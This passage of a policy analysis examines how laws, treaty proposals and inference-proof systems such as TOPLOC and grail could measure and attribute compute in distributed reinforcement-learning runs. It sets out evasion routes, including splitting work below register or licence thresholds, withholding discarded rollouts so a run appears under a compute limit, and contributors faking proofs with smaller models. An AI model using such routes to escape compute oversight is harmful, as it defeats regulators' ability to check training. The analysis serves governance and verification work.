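Some rules apply to suppliers of compute regardless of who develops the model. The simplest are customer checks, which require a cloud company to find out who is renting its machines. In January 2026, the United States began reviewing some exports of advanced chips to China case by case, on conditions that include customer checks and safeguards on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters must also list intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other places, as PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* explains.

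A cloud company can't tell from a customer's name whether the customer is generating rollouts or running a chatbot, but it could look for repeated downloads of new weights. Contributors have to download each new version of the policy, whereas a chatbot company can keep the same weights for weeks.

Customers can also split a job among several cloud companies so that none of them sees much of it. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring. They think that data volumes and internet addresses might reveal the splitting, but that detection will be difficult unless the companies share information. They were describing machines that each train a copy of the model and exchange corrections. Rollouts are easier to split because the machines generating them don't need to exchange corrections.

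Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required owners of very large clusters to report their location and computing power. A cluster qualified if its machines were in one data centre, had network connections above 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak, or half as many at their 8-bit peak. Contributors scattered around the world would have had nothing to report. The cloud company with 90% of the rollouts would need about 63,000 H100s for three months, assuming 10% of peak speed, so its duty to report would have depended on whether peak speed was counted at 8 or 16 bits.

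The US licensing rule of November 2026 fits rollouts better. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the party doing so knows that a data centre will use them to supply a significant volume of compute to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. The Bureau is concerned with both training and running advanced models, so nobody has to decide whether a rollout is training. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, but rollouts do not resemble them.

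"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed adjusted for number format, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This is the performance of about 758 H100s. The rule also covers later changes in use, so a data centre that bought its chips for something else needs a licence before generating rollouts on that scale for a Chinese coordinator.

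About 23 unconnected data centres, each just under the limit, could generate all of the example run's rollouts in a year at 10% of peak speed. The Bureau counts "linked data centers" together, and Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Contributors that take work from a common counter and hold copies of the same weights fit part of that description. But the rule seems meant for one operator with several sites, and a few gaming cards at home would hardly count as a data centre.

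Small contributors may also benefit from an older policy. In 2009, the Bureau concluded that supplying computing capacity through grid or cloud computing was not subject to export controls, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The new rule narrows that position without abandoning it, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new licence requirement for remote access doesn't apply to an American or European coordinator, however many chips it rents.

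### A register of clusters above 16 chips

A much stricter proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to be led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23, and would require approval for runs above 10^22. Its definition of training includes reinforcement learning, so the example run would be illegal, at 660 times the limit. The remaining question is whether anyone would detect it.

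Under the draft, each country has 120 days to register every cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, and then updates the register at least every 90 days. Each entry includes the location, number and type of the chips, and their serial numbers where available. These clusters must be in declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

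If each contributor in the example run has a server with eight H100s, each server is below the threshold. But the definition of a cluster also covers chips that are "networked to perform workloads together", with no limit on distance. Machines that generate rollouts for the same batch seem to meet that description. The whole pool would then be one cluster of 80,000 H100s, and the contributors would have to move their servers into declared facilities. A volunteer with one gaming card would have to do the same after joining a large enough pool. Scher and colleagues probably didn't intend this, since they say the limits should be high enough that ordinary people don't break them.

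If the phrase doesn't cover such pools, outside rollouts open a gap in the proposal. The coordinator of the example run still couldn't hide, because its updates alone would take 24 years on 16 H100s at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. A smaller run would be easier to hide. Sixteen H100s would need 73 days to perform 10^23 FLOP, the limit for further training of an existing model. If outsiders generate the rollouts in the same proportion as in the example run, the coordinator performs only 1.8×10^22 FLOP, which takes 13 days. About 45 contributors with 16 H100s each could supply the rest in the same time at 10% of peak speed, and none of them would appear on the register. The draft forbids using small clusters for prohibited training, but governments would have to discover the violation through informants, interviews or intelligence work.

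Large suppliers would be on the register, but inspectors might still misread what they were doing. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables, so that they can run models but can't train them. These chips could still generate rollouts for a trainer elsewhere. Another of their methods, having inspectors rerun declared workloads, looks more promising, because an operator that claims to be running an existing model would find it hard to explain why the weights change with every training step. Scher and colleagues warn more generally that new methods that make much better use of inference would be a major risk to the agreement.

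| Rule | 10,000 contributors with eight H100s each | One cloud company with 63,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Little or nothing, unless they rent out their machines | Identify the coordinator, but not what it is computing |
| Order 14110 (revoked) | No report | Report of the cluster if its 8-bit speed counts |
| US rule of November 2026, Chinese coordinator | Probably no licence | Licence needed |
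| US rule of November 2026, American or European coordinator | No licence for remote access | No licence for remote access |
| Scher and colleagues' proposal | Register only if the pool is one cluster | Register and inspections |

### What would have to change before no coordinator remained

The November rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters, and a run that participants organise through shared software might have no headquarters. Kryś and colleagues describe two ways a network of contributors can remain centralised. In algorithmic centralisation, one server combines everybody's work into the model. In operational centralisation, an organisation tells the machines what to do and monitors them. A run without a coordinator would have to remove both, and participants would also need to take over some decisions specific to reinforcement learning.

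Choosing tasks is one of them. INTELLECT-2 already assigned problems by formula, but the company had selected the problems and written the scoring rules, which largely determine what the policy learns. Without a company, participants would have to vote on new tasks or agree in advance on a rule for adding them.

Updates are the hardest part to hand over, because participants have to compute each one and agree on the result even though some of them may be cheating. Several machines could repeat each update and compare answers, but if ten machines did this in the example run, update compute would rise from 1.2×10^25 to 1.2×10^26 FLOP, more than the whole run originally used. Dividing each update among the machines avoids the repetition but requires them to exchange far more data.

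Releasing the weights is easy by comparison, because any contributor could publish its own copy.

According to Kryś and colleagues, no training protocol had become fully decentralised by mid-2025, although some developers were aiming for that. The best-known projects since then remain far from it. The grail system relies on a trainer. Gensyn's RL Swarm does without one only because its peers don't share a model, so each peer coordinates its own small run. All these projects also need someone to maintain the software, and anyone who can change the software can change the rules for tasks and updates.

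### Ooki DAO and Lido DAO

A large run without a company would probably need some way to make decisions and pay for work. One existing way is a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO. People who hold its digital tokens vote on proposals, and software on a blockchain carries out at least some of the decisions. Two cases in the federal court for Northern California show how judges have treated DAOs when nobody had registered a company.

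In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets, sued a DAO that ran a cryptocurrency trading platform. The platform's founders had transferred control from their company to the token holders. In December 2022, the court ruled that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association under California law, and that the agency had properly delivered the lawsuit by posting it in the DAO's online forum and help chat. In June 2023, the court held that the DAO was a "person" under the commodities law, imposed a penalty of about $640,000 and ordered its website shut down.

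The judgment is weaker as a precedent than it sounds, because the DAO did not appear in court and lost by default. It was also against the organisation, not individual token holders. The agency argued that people became members by voting with their tokens. One of its commissioners, Summer Mersinger, objected that this would discourage people from taking part in governance.

The second case dealt more fully with who is behind a DAO. Lido pools its users' cryptocurrency, uses it to help run the Ethereum blockchain, and keeps part of the reward. Andrew Samuels, who had lost money on Lido's tokens, sued the DAO and four investment firms for selling unregistered securities. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let most of the case proceed because Samuels had adequately alleged that Lido was a general partnership.

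In California, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, whether or not they intend to. An entity appearing on Lido's side argued that Lido was only software that anyone could copy. Chhabria answered that, according to the complaint, Lido made decisions by vote, held a treasury and had hired more than 70 employees, which software doesn't do. The investors argued that a partnership can't let strangers join by buying tokens. He replied that partners can agree to change the usual rules, even without a written agreement.

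General partners are each liable for the partnership's full obligations, so it mattered which investors were partners. Paradigm had reportedly guided Lido's development, and Andreessen Horowitz had announced that it would take part in governance, so both stayed in the case. Dragonfly was a closer call, but it stayed in too because it had used its tokens to vote for a sale of more tokens to itself. Chhabria dismissed Robot Ventures because the complaint showed little more than that it had bought tokens.

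These rulings came at an early stage, when the judge had to assume that the complaint's facts were true. He left open whether the partnership included only the founders or everyone who had ever voted or held a token. The news site DL News reported that Miles Jennings, a lawyer at Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, told followers that even posting in a forum could now make someone liable. It also quoted a commentator who called such reactions overblown. Jennings's reading is hard to reconcile with the dismissal of Robot Ventures, though the open question about small token holders gives it some support.

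### Payment, tokens and votes

These cases suggest that a contributor's decisions matter more than the amount of compute it supplies. Someone who receives a fixed price for each accepted rollout is a supplier. In California, even a share of the profits doesn't create a presumption of partnership if it is payment for an independent contractor's services.

A contributor paid in tokens looks more like Robot Ventures. Holding tokens was not enough for Chhabria, but he might have decided differently with evidence that the firm had taken part in governance. A contributor who votes on the base model, the tasks or the scoring rule helps make decisions that a coordinator would otherwise make. In the example run, though, each of 10,000 equal contributors would have 0.01% of the votes. Samuels argued that Lido's partners were those able to participate meaningfully in the business, and a contributor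 with so small a share probably doesn't qualify. The cloud company with 90% of the rollouts would be in a very different position if it were paid in voting tokens, because it could decide everything alone.

If a court found a partnership, the regulator would have a single "person" to attribute the compute to. As with New York's wider definition of a person, the total in the example run would stay below 10^26 FLOP unless the partnership also made the base model. The partnership would be even less likely to reach the $500 million revenue threshold for the heaviest duties. Lido, for example, handled more than $30 billion of its users' cryptocurrency but made only about $50 million a year in fees, by the court's estimate.

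If contributors were partners, someone who had supplied a ten-thousandth of the rollouts could owe an entire penalty and would then have to recover the rest from the other partners. People who bought tokens later might also inherit liabilities from before they joined, a risk described on Eric Goldman's blog in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes* (2024). The post suggests setting up a corporation or another legal entity that protects investors. Doing so would also give regulators an identifiable coordinator.

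### "Other body" in the EU

Whether the contributors form a partnership matters less under the EU's AI Act. Its definition of a provider covers natural and legal persons, public authorities, agencies and any "other body", which seems broad enough to include an unregistered DAO. This reading also fits the European Commission's suggestion that a consortium itself might sometimes be the provider.

The requirement of commercial activity is more difficult. The Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on EU product rules, calls for a case-by-case assessment based on factors such as how regularly the supplier provides products and what it intends. Occasional supplies by hobbyists normally don't count. A DAO that sells tokens to finance its training, or charges for access to the model, would have trouble qualifying as a hobbyist. Volunteers who publish one set of weights and earn nothing have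 a good argument that their activity isn't commercial. The Commission also removed some models from its reference examples because non-commercial groups had trained them only for research, and it considered them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

California's partnership test is similarly limited to businesses run for profit. The volunteers in a run could still be an unincorporated association, which in California doesn't have to seek profit, and a regulator could sue the association as the CFTC sued Ooki DAO. But members of a non-profit association aren't liable for its debts merely because they are members, so there might be nobody to pay a penalty. The AI Act doesn't itself make the members of an "other body" pay the body's fines, so whether they have to pay depends on national law.

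"Nobody" is therefore a realistic answer mainly for a non-commercial run whose participants follow fixed software and make few decisions together. Even then, someone has to choose the base model, write the first tasks and start the software. California's phrase "initiated the training" describes that person fairly well, although it is less clear that a founder who leaves on the first day has "used" the compute that others supply afterwards. A regulator would also have to find the founders. One of Lido's three founders lived in Cyprus, another on a remote Australian island territory and the third at an unknown address, which is probably why Samuels pursued the investors.

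## What do inference proofs and public ledgers show about compute?

Someone has to measure the compute used for rollouts, whoever the law charges with it. Contributors' reports are unreliable when the coordinator pays per rollout, because a contributor then earns more by claiming work it didn't do. It could run a smaller model, stop answers early or submit old text. Projects that let strangers join have therefore developed checks that don't depend on contributors' honesty. These checks are meant to stop contributors from overstating their work, while a regulator would mostly worry that a coordinator understates its total.

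### How TOPLOC checks a rollout

INTELLECT-2's inference proofs use a method called TOPLOC. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a replacement for two older approaches that needs less computation or storage. The first is a cryptographic proof that a computation was correct. With one such system, zkLLM, proving one token from a 13-billion-weight model took 986 seconds, so a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days. The second is to store the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, so that a checker can compare them with its own. For 100,000 texts of 4,096 tokens each from a 70-billion-weight model, the last layer's activations alone would fill 6.7 terabytes.

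TOPLOC stores a small part of the activations. After the last layer, a model has a list of several thousand numbers for each token, which depend on the weights and all the text so far. Every 32 tokens, the contributor's machine picks the 128 numbers with the largest magnitude from one such list. It uses the largest because chips round differently, which hardly affects large numbers but can turn a small one into zero on one chip and not on another.

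The machine then compresses the 128 positions and values. Exactly one polynomial of degree 127 or less passes through 128 points, so storing its coefficients is enough to recover every point. The coefficients take 256 bytes, and a number needed to decode them takes two more. A rollout of 8,000 tokens therefore has about 65 kilobytes of proofs.

The validator has the same weights and the finished text, so it can run the whole rollout through the model in one parallel pass instead of generating it again. It finds its own 128 largest numbers at each checkpoint and compares them with the polynomial's values at the same positions. A floating-point number has an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The proof fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also fails if, where the exponents match, the mantissas differ by a mean of more than 10 units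 or a median of more than 8.

### Faster, but with the same arithmetic

Jaghouar and colleagues measured that the proofs slowed contributors' generation by about 1%, because the CPU computes them while the GPU keeps generating. They report that checking is up to 100 times faster than generation.

The validator's pass also takes about 2N FLOP per token, so it does roughly as much arithmetic as the contributor did. It finishes sooner only because it avoids the memory bottleneck.

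Checking can plausibly be 100 times faster than generation if the generating chip writes a single rollout at under half a percent of its peak speed. The gap is smaller when a contributor generates many rollouts at once, because the chip then runs closer to its peak. If generation reaches 5% of peak and the validator's pass reaches 40%, checking takes about an eighth of the chip time. Checking every rollout in the example run would take another 5.4×10^25 FLOP on the trusted machines, and checking one in ten would need 5.4×10^24. The coordinator therefore has a strong reason to check only a sample.

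### How reliable is the detection?

Ong and colleagues made and checked proofs using A100 data-centre chips, RTX 4090 gaming cards and three different attention programs. In honest runs, at most 28 of the 128 exponents differed. At least 125 differed when another model had generated the text. Hidden instructions added to the prompt also changed many exponents, at least 67 even for a short one to praise tacos. The limit of 38 differing exponents separated all the honest cases from all the dishonest ones.

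These tests used 400 prompts and 512-token answers, while INTELLECT-2 allowed answers of about 32,000 tokens. Rounding differences build up over a long text, though they grew only slowly in the measurements. Tests of this size could also have missed rare errors that might appear among hundreds of thousands of rollouts.

Small changes to the model are harder to detect. Ong and colleagues found only a narrow margin between 8-bit and 16-bit generation, and they expect slight fine-tuning to be difficult to spot. This matters for reinforcement learning, where each version of the policy is a slight modification of the last. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights don't change from one step to the next in the 16-bit format used for generation. They nevertheless describe the proofs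 in grail, the Bittensor system, as preventing rollouts from outdated versions, which seems optimistic for consecutive versions. Using the previous version wouldn't change the compute count, because both versions need the same number of operations.

### Did the policy choose the words?

TOPLOC tests whether the claimed model processed a text, not whether it wrote it. A contributor could have a small, fast model write the answer and then run the policy over it once to make valid proofs. INTELLECT-2's validators therefore also check the probability the policy gives to each token. If the policy wrote the text, most tokens have a probability near 1. If a smaller model wrote it, a second cluster appears near 0, made up of tokens the policy would rarely have chosen.

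Contributors can also save work by ending a rollout early, so each rollout must either reach the maximum length or end with an end-of-text token to which the policy gave a probability above 10%. The validators also rerun the formula that assigns problems, and they check that the file is formatted correctly and that the reported scores are within the allowed range.

Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025), the announcement of a later project to generate training data, acknowledges that the original TOPLOC couldn't detect changes in how a contributor picks tokens. The company's second version makes the randomness repeatable. A model can pick its next token by adding a random number g to the log-probability of every candidate and taking the highest total:

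next token = the v with the largest value of log π(v) + g(v)

If the random numbers come from a known seed, the validator can compute which token should have been sampled at every position, again in parallel and with a small margin for rounding. A contributor that used another model to generate the text would eventually submit tokens that don't match.

The second version also covers models that several machines run together, each holding some of the layers. If an output fails, validators replay the proofs stage by stage, find the first faulty machine and cut its reward. The coordinator still rejects the output, even though the honest machines did their share of the computation.

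### Random checks and penalties

Sampling works only if getting caught costs enough. Suppose the coordinator pays R for a file, an honest contributor spends c on generating it, validators check a random share p of files, and anyone they catch loses the payment and a further amount L. Honest work earns R − c. If faking costs nothing and every check succeeds, cheating earns (1 − p)R − pL on average. Cheating pays if

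c > p(R + L)

If 10% of files are checked and generating a file costs 70% of the payment for it, L has to be more than six times that payment. Repeated cheating is riskier, since a contributor that fakes 50 files has about a 0.5% chance of never being caught.

If a file failed, INTELLECT-2's contributors faced expulsion and "slashing", which normally means losing a deposit. The code, which is on BaseScan, a website for inspecting the Base blockchain, includes a component for managing deposits. But Prime Intellect had put this code on Base's test version, where tokens normally have no market value, so expulsion was probably the more serious penalty. In an open pool, though, an expelled contributor may be able to return under a new address.

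Some payment rules make over-claiming unusually attractive. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a network in which a participant's score rises with the fourth power of its share of all valid rollouts, so doubling that share multiplies the score by 16. The rule is meant to stop people from splitting one operation into many identities, and it does this well, because two half-sized identities together score only an eighth as much as one full-sized identity. But a participant that pads its output by 10% with undetected fakes raises its score by about 46% relative to the others, so a system that pays this way depends heavily on its proofs.

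### Grail's four-byte sketches

Grail uses the same idea as TOPLOC with less data. For each token it checks, it takes the 32 largest activations. It sorts these into 16 size classes for positive numbers and 16 for negative ones, on a logarithmic scale, so that small rounding differences rarely change the class. It then combines the classes b into one number, the sketch:

s = r₁b₁ + r₂b₂ + … + r₃₂b₃₂

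The multipliers r are random whole numbers from −127 to 127 that both sides can derive. A sketch takes four bytes, about half of what TOPLOC uses per token. The validator recomputes the sketch at 16 positions and accepts small differences, allowing larger ones later in the text.

Templar Research calculate that a forger has at most a 0.16% chance of guessing one sketch and practically none of guessing all 16, which they compare to 148 bits of security. This assumes that every value is equally likely, but sums of 32 random terms cluster around zero, so someone who always guessed zero would be right more than 1% of the time. Guessing all 16 would still be practically impossible, so the more realistic danger is cheating that doesn't require guessing.

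Soon after grail started, some participants let a smaller model write the answers and used the right model only for the proofs. Others slightly changed the first few tokens of an answer to slip in the solution, and answers became much shorter because the policy no longer had to reason. Templar Research responded by checking token probabilities, as Prime Intellect had. It tried several statistics, including one for detecting two clusters, but only the 10th percentile of the probabilities and, in harder cases, the median worked consistently. It applies these to the whole answer and separately to its beginning, where the edits tend to be.

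A participant whose rollout fails the sketch check is immediately banned for about two hours. Probability checks sometimes fail honest rollouts, so they lead to a ban only if a significant share of a participant's sampled rollouts fail. Grail's validators also recompute the reward for each sampled answer, which INTELLECT-2's don't. Grail's trainer uses rollouts from participants with good records before the checks finish, so a rollout's use in training doesn't prove that it passed.

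### Other recent methods

Cryptographers are trying to make stronger proofs fast enough to be practical. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) build on the observation that two models with sufficiently different outputs must also have different activations. Their proofs take milliseconds instead of minutes, but they give little protection against a substitute model whose outputs are almost the same, such as the previous version of a policy.

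Templar Research also want to borrow from LOGIC, a 2025 method that applies statistical tests to token probabilities. They don't consider their current checks a complete defence against speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them.

The Bittensor project engy serves open models on consumer graphics cards and attaches a TOPLOC proof to every response. It is adding random audits in which an auditor recalculates individual matrix multiplications, the basic operations of a forward pass. It also publishes a fingerprint of each model's weights so the operator can't replace them unnoticed. This approach could also work for rollouts, but a coordinator would need to publish a new fingerprint for each version of the policy.

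Valid proofs also don't guarantee that a rollout's content is harmless. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) showed that models can learn unwanted behaviour from rollouts that earn high rewards.

### Can a reader add up the ledger?

Besides proofs, INTELLECT-2 had a public, decentralised ledger, a database that many computers maintain together. The ledger identified the training run, its owner and its contributors. Each participant signed transactions with a cryptographic address. Whenever a contributor uploaded a file, the ledger received an event that prompted the validators to check the file.

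Jaghouar and colleagues list "worker contributions" among the ledger's contents but don't specify the unit. To calculate FLOP, a reader would need the number of tokens in each file, the size of the model and the result of the check. The rollouts were in ordinary storage outside the ledger. Counting upload events would give the number of files, including any that failed.

Even a reliable count of rollouts would give only a wide range for the compute used. In the main run, requested lengths ranged from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, so the same number of rollouts could take five times as much computation at the longest length as at the shortest. An overall average per rollout wouldn't give correct totals for individual contributors, because the system assigned shorter answers to weaker machines. If the ledger stored a token count for each accepted file, the counts could simply be added up, and the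 example run's 270 trillion tokens would convert directly into 5.4×10^25 FLOP.

Scores are even harder to interpret than counts. On Bittensor, a reader could take the fourth root of grail's scores to estimate each participant's share of the output, provided nothing else had affected the scores. Getting a total from those shares would require at least one known count. According to Miahi and Belilovsky, grail's participants were anonymous and didn't disclose their hardware, so the European Commission's method based on chips and hours wouldn't work either. But grail published its rollouts as they came in, so anyone who saved them could have counted the tokens.

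One contributor can also control several addresses. The INTELLECT-2 paper acknowledges 18 contributors, mostly by pseudonym, while Epoch AI counted more than 800 machines. The list may be incomplete, but it suggests that some people ran many machines. To work out each contributor's share, a regulator would first have to find out which addresses belong to the same contributor.

### A minimum, but no maximum

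A valid proof is good evidence that somebody ran a model of the claimed size over a given text. Adding up such texts gives a minimum for the rollout compute:

C_min = 2N · V · (1 − f)

V is the number of tokens in accepted rollouts, without duplicates, and f is the largest share of them that could plausibly be invalid. If validators check 3,000 files at random and none fails, f is at most about 0.1% with 95% confidence, as long as the checks are reliable. Checking only a sample therefore lowers the minimum very little. An outsider who doesn't trust the coordinator's validators could repeat the checks with the text, the proofs and the right version of the weights.

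The minimum depends heavily on which rollouts the coordinator has kept. In the example run, the trainer uses 20 trillion of the 270 trillion generated tokens. Proofs for those 20 trillion support 4×10^24 FLOP of rollout compute. Adding the stated figures for the updates and the base model gives a total of 5.6×10^25 FLOP, well below California's threshold. If the coordinator has also kept every valid rollout that it excluded from training for lack of a learning signal, the proofs support the full 5.4×10^25 FLOP of rollout compute, and the total is 1.06×10^26.

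A complete set of proofs can show that a run crossed a compute threshold, but no set can show that a run stayed below one, because a coordinator could leave out some of the rollouts it generated and present valid proofs for the rest.

### What shortcuts do to the estimate

Letting a small model write the text does little to undermine the minimum compute estimate. The contributor saves time but still has to run the policy over the whole text to make the proofs, which takes 2N FLOP per token even if the text is worthless for training.

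Honest speculative decoding raises the true figure. If the policy processes five drafted tokens for every three it keeps, it uses about 3.3N FLOP per submitted token, and the small model's drafts come on top. Other shortcuts can make 2N per token too high:

| What the contributor's machine does | Operations per submitted token | An estimate of 2N is |
|---|---|---|
| Generates with the policy | 2N plus attention | Slightly too low |
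| Lets a small model write, then runs the policy once for the proofs | 2N plus attention and the small model's work | Too low |
| Uses speculative decoding | More than 2N | Too low |
| Generates in 8 bits instead of 16 | About 2N | About right, unless the law ignores integer operations |
| Reads a shared prompt once for all 16 answers | Less than 2N for the prompt | Slightly too high if the prompt counts 16 times |
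| Submits copied text with copied proofs | Almost none | Far too high |
| Runs a smaller model that imitates the policy's last layer | Less than 2N | Too high |

If a prompt has 400 tokens and each answer has 8,000, processing the prompt once instead of once per answer saves less than 5% of the compute. The saving can be much larger in long conversations, where the machine would otherwise process the earlier text again before every reply. A careful minimum estimate of compute therefore counts shared text once. Removing duplicates deals with copied answers, which are easy to notice because the problems are assigned.

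The most serious threat to the minimum is a small model that imitates the large one's last layer, because it could produce valid proofs without the claimed operations. Ong and colleagues consider this unlikely, since a small model that could do so would be about as capable as the large one. They are less sure about undertrained large models, which might be easier to imitate.

### Why rejected rollouts may leave no record

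Many rollouts never get a stored proof. A contributor's machine may abandon an answer when new weights arrive, or finish after the batch is full, and the contributor has no reason to keep text that nobody will pay for. When a file fails validation, the ledger may still show the upload, but not how long the text was. The failed file may still have used compute, since an honest file in the wrong format takes as much to generate as a correct one.

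Rollouts without a learning signal can pass every check before the trainer drops them. They make up most of the rollout compute in the example run, and grail also produced three to four times as many rollouts as its trainer could use. Only the coordinator is likely to have all of them, and it gains little from storing them. Cost is a weak reason not to keep proofs, since TOPLOC proofs for all 270 trillion tokens would take about 2.2 petabytes, which anyone able to train a model of that size could afford to store.

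Old proofs also can't be checked without the weights they refer to. INTELLECT-2's relay servers kept only the last five versions of the policy, so a later check would depend on copies held elsewhere. Keeping every version takes much less space if only the changed weights are stored. Miahi and Belilovsky did this for a 7-billion-weight model, cutting the average update from 14 gigabytes to 108 megabytes while still reproducing each version exactly.

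Records can also disappear along with the organisation that kept them. Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit* reports that Covenant AI, which ran grail, left Bittensor in April 2026. The blockchain may preserve the participants' scores, but grail kept its rollouts and weights in ordinary cloud storage, where they last only as long as somebody pays to store them.

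## Can an outsider check the total without trusted logs?

To clear a run that claims to be below a compute threshold, a regulator needs a maximum. The run's total is

C = C_recorded + C_missing

and inference proofs can confirm only the recorded part. The regulator therefore needs a limit on the missing part, or good evidence that the records are complete. It can't simply rely on the coordinator for this, because a coordinator near a threshold gains by reporting less.

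*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for treaties between states. Inspectors would have to check the uses of compute that a developer declares and also rule out undeclared ones. The second task requires accounting for all the work of known data centres and checking that there are no hidden data centres or large, scattered collections of chips. Together, the example run's 10,000 contributors have such a collection. Current rules attempt none of this, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the UK and the revoked US order all relied on developers' self-reported figures.

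### The finished weights don't reveal the total

Anyone with a finished model can count its weights and estimate how much compute each token took, but can't determine how many tokens the contributors generated. Suppose two coordinators train on the same 20 trillion tokens in the same order. One chose its tasks so well that it discarded nothing, while the other generated 270 trillion tokens and kept 20 trillion. Their trainers perform the same updates and produce the same weights, apart from rounding, but the first run's total is 5.6×10^25 FLOP and the second's is 1.06×10^26. A regulator therefore couldn't determine from the weights which side of California's threshold a run was on.

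Testing what the model can do doesn't help either, because the two models are equally capable. An outsider has to look for evidence of the work itself in the training record, the contributors' accounts or the hardware.

### Replaying parts of the training

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out an early scheme for governments that don't trust the developers they oversee. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the weights in the chip's memory and stores a fingerprint of the copy. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, with its data, settings and regular copies of the weights. Inspectors use a directory of chip owners to pick a random sample of chips, then ask for the transcript that explains each fingerprint. They rerun short segments of the training to check whether the data leads from one saved version of the weights to the next.

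*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way to do some of these checks with less compute. For a short time after training on a text, a language model predicts that text better than other text, so a checker can test whether the claimed data went into a segment without retraining it. Testing 1% of the data this way would add about 1.3% to the compute used for training. The main experiments used a model with only 124 million weights, but the effect was stronger in larger models.

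The memory test works only for data the checker knows about. Retraining a segment can expose extra data, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their checks could miss a modest amount added in a few places. This weakness matters to a regulator enforcing a compute threshold, because the regulator needs to find work the developer didn't report.

Reinforcement learning is even harder to check. To stop a developer from inventing a transcript afterwards, Choi and colleagues calculate the starting weights and the order of the data from a fingerprint of the whole dataset. They exclude reinforcement learning because its rollouts don't exist when training starts, so they can't be fingerprinted. Shavit saw the same difficulty. Choi and colleagues do extend the method to data that arrives in large batches, and a coordinator could perhaps adapt this, but a coordinator that generates its own batches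 has more control over their contents than one that receives them from elsewhere.

Replay could still confirm the coordinator's own share of the example run quite well. Rerunning 1% of the updates would take 1.2×10^23 FLOP. But the discarded rollouts never entered training, so even a perfect replay would miss the 5×10^25 FLOP used on them.

Shavit's chip snapshots could in principle catch them. He suggests treating chips that only run a model much like chips that train one. A snapshot from a contributor's chip would then match some version of the policy, whether or not the trainer later used the text. If inspectors sampled chips at random, they could use the share of matching snapshots to estimate how much chip time the run had used, including discarded work.

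Such a scheme might not need many inspectors. For a run of 1.27×10^26 FLOP, Shavit calculates that inspecting about 6,000 chips a year would give a 90% chance of finding at least one incriminating chip, even if the world had 10 million such chips. He assumes that an inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, though that would be hard if the chips were spread across 10,000 places.

Shavit's scheme guarantees detection only for runs that reach at least twice the limit, which he defends on the grounds that smaller violations add little capability. A regulator could test for half the limit, but it would then also catch runs that had broken no rule. Shavit also leaves out consumer graphics cards, because monitoring people's own computers would be unacceptable and because the largest training runs need specialised chips with fast connections. Outside rollouts weaken only the second reason,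 since the machines generating them don't need such connections.

### Working back from published rollouts

If the coordinator publishes the rollouts it trained on, an outsider can count their tokens. The total then depends on the share d that the coordinator discarded:

tokens generated = tokens kept / (1 − d)

In the example run, the coordinator kept 20 trillion tokens and discarded 92.6%, which gives an estimate of 270 trillion. The formula is very sensitive to d when d is high. If the coordinator reported 91.6% instead, the estimate would be 238 trillion tokens and the total would fall just below 10^26, which would change the legal result.

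An outsider could estimate d without relying on the coordinator's figure, at least where most discards come from the filter for groups with identical rewards. Using saved versions of the policy and the list of tasks, it could generate groups of 16 answers and count how many groups the filter would drop. About 3,000 groups, spread over the whole run, would give the rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. At 8,000 tokens per answer, this would take less than 10^20 FLOP, around a millionth of the rollout compute.

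This seems to be the way to check a high discard rate that takes the least work, but it shows how many rollouts the filter should have dropped, not how many the contributors generated. It misses late, failed and unfinished attempts, and any work outside the declared run. The outsider also has to trust that the saved versions and the task list are genuine, which replaying some of the updates would help to confirm. The groups would also have to be similar in length, or the share of groups would differ from the share of tokens.

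Numbering each machine's submissions would help an outsider check whether any are missing. INTELLECT-2's formula for assigning problems already uses the number of files a machine has submitted for the current step. If the coordinator published each file's number with it, an outsider who found only files 1, 2 and 4 from a machine would know that file 3 was missing. The outsider still couldn't tell if a machine's last file, or all of its files, were missing.

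### Comparing the contributors' records with the coordinator's

Contributors have their own records, such as payment receipts, cloud bills and electricity readings. A regulator could compare these with the coordinator's figures, much as tax authorities compare what an employer reports paying with what its employees report earning. The comparison is useful because contributors don't share the coordinator's reason to underreport.

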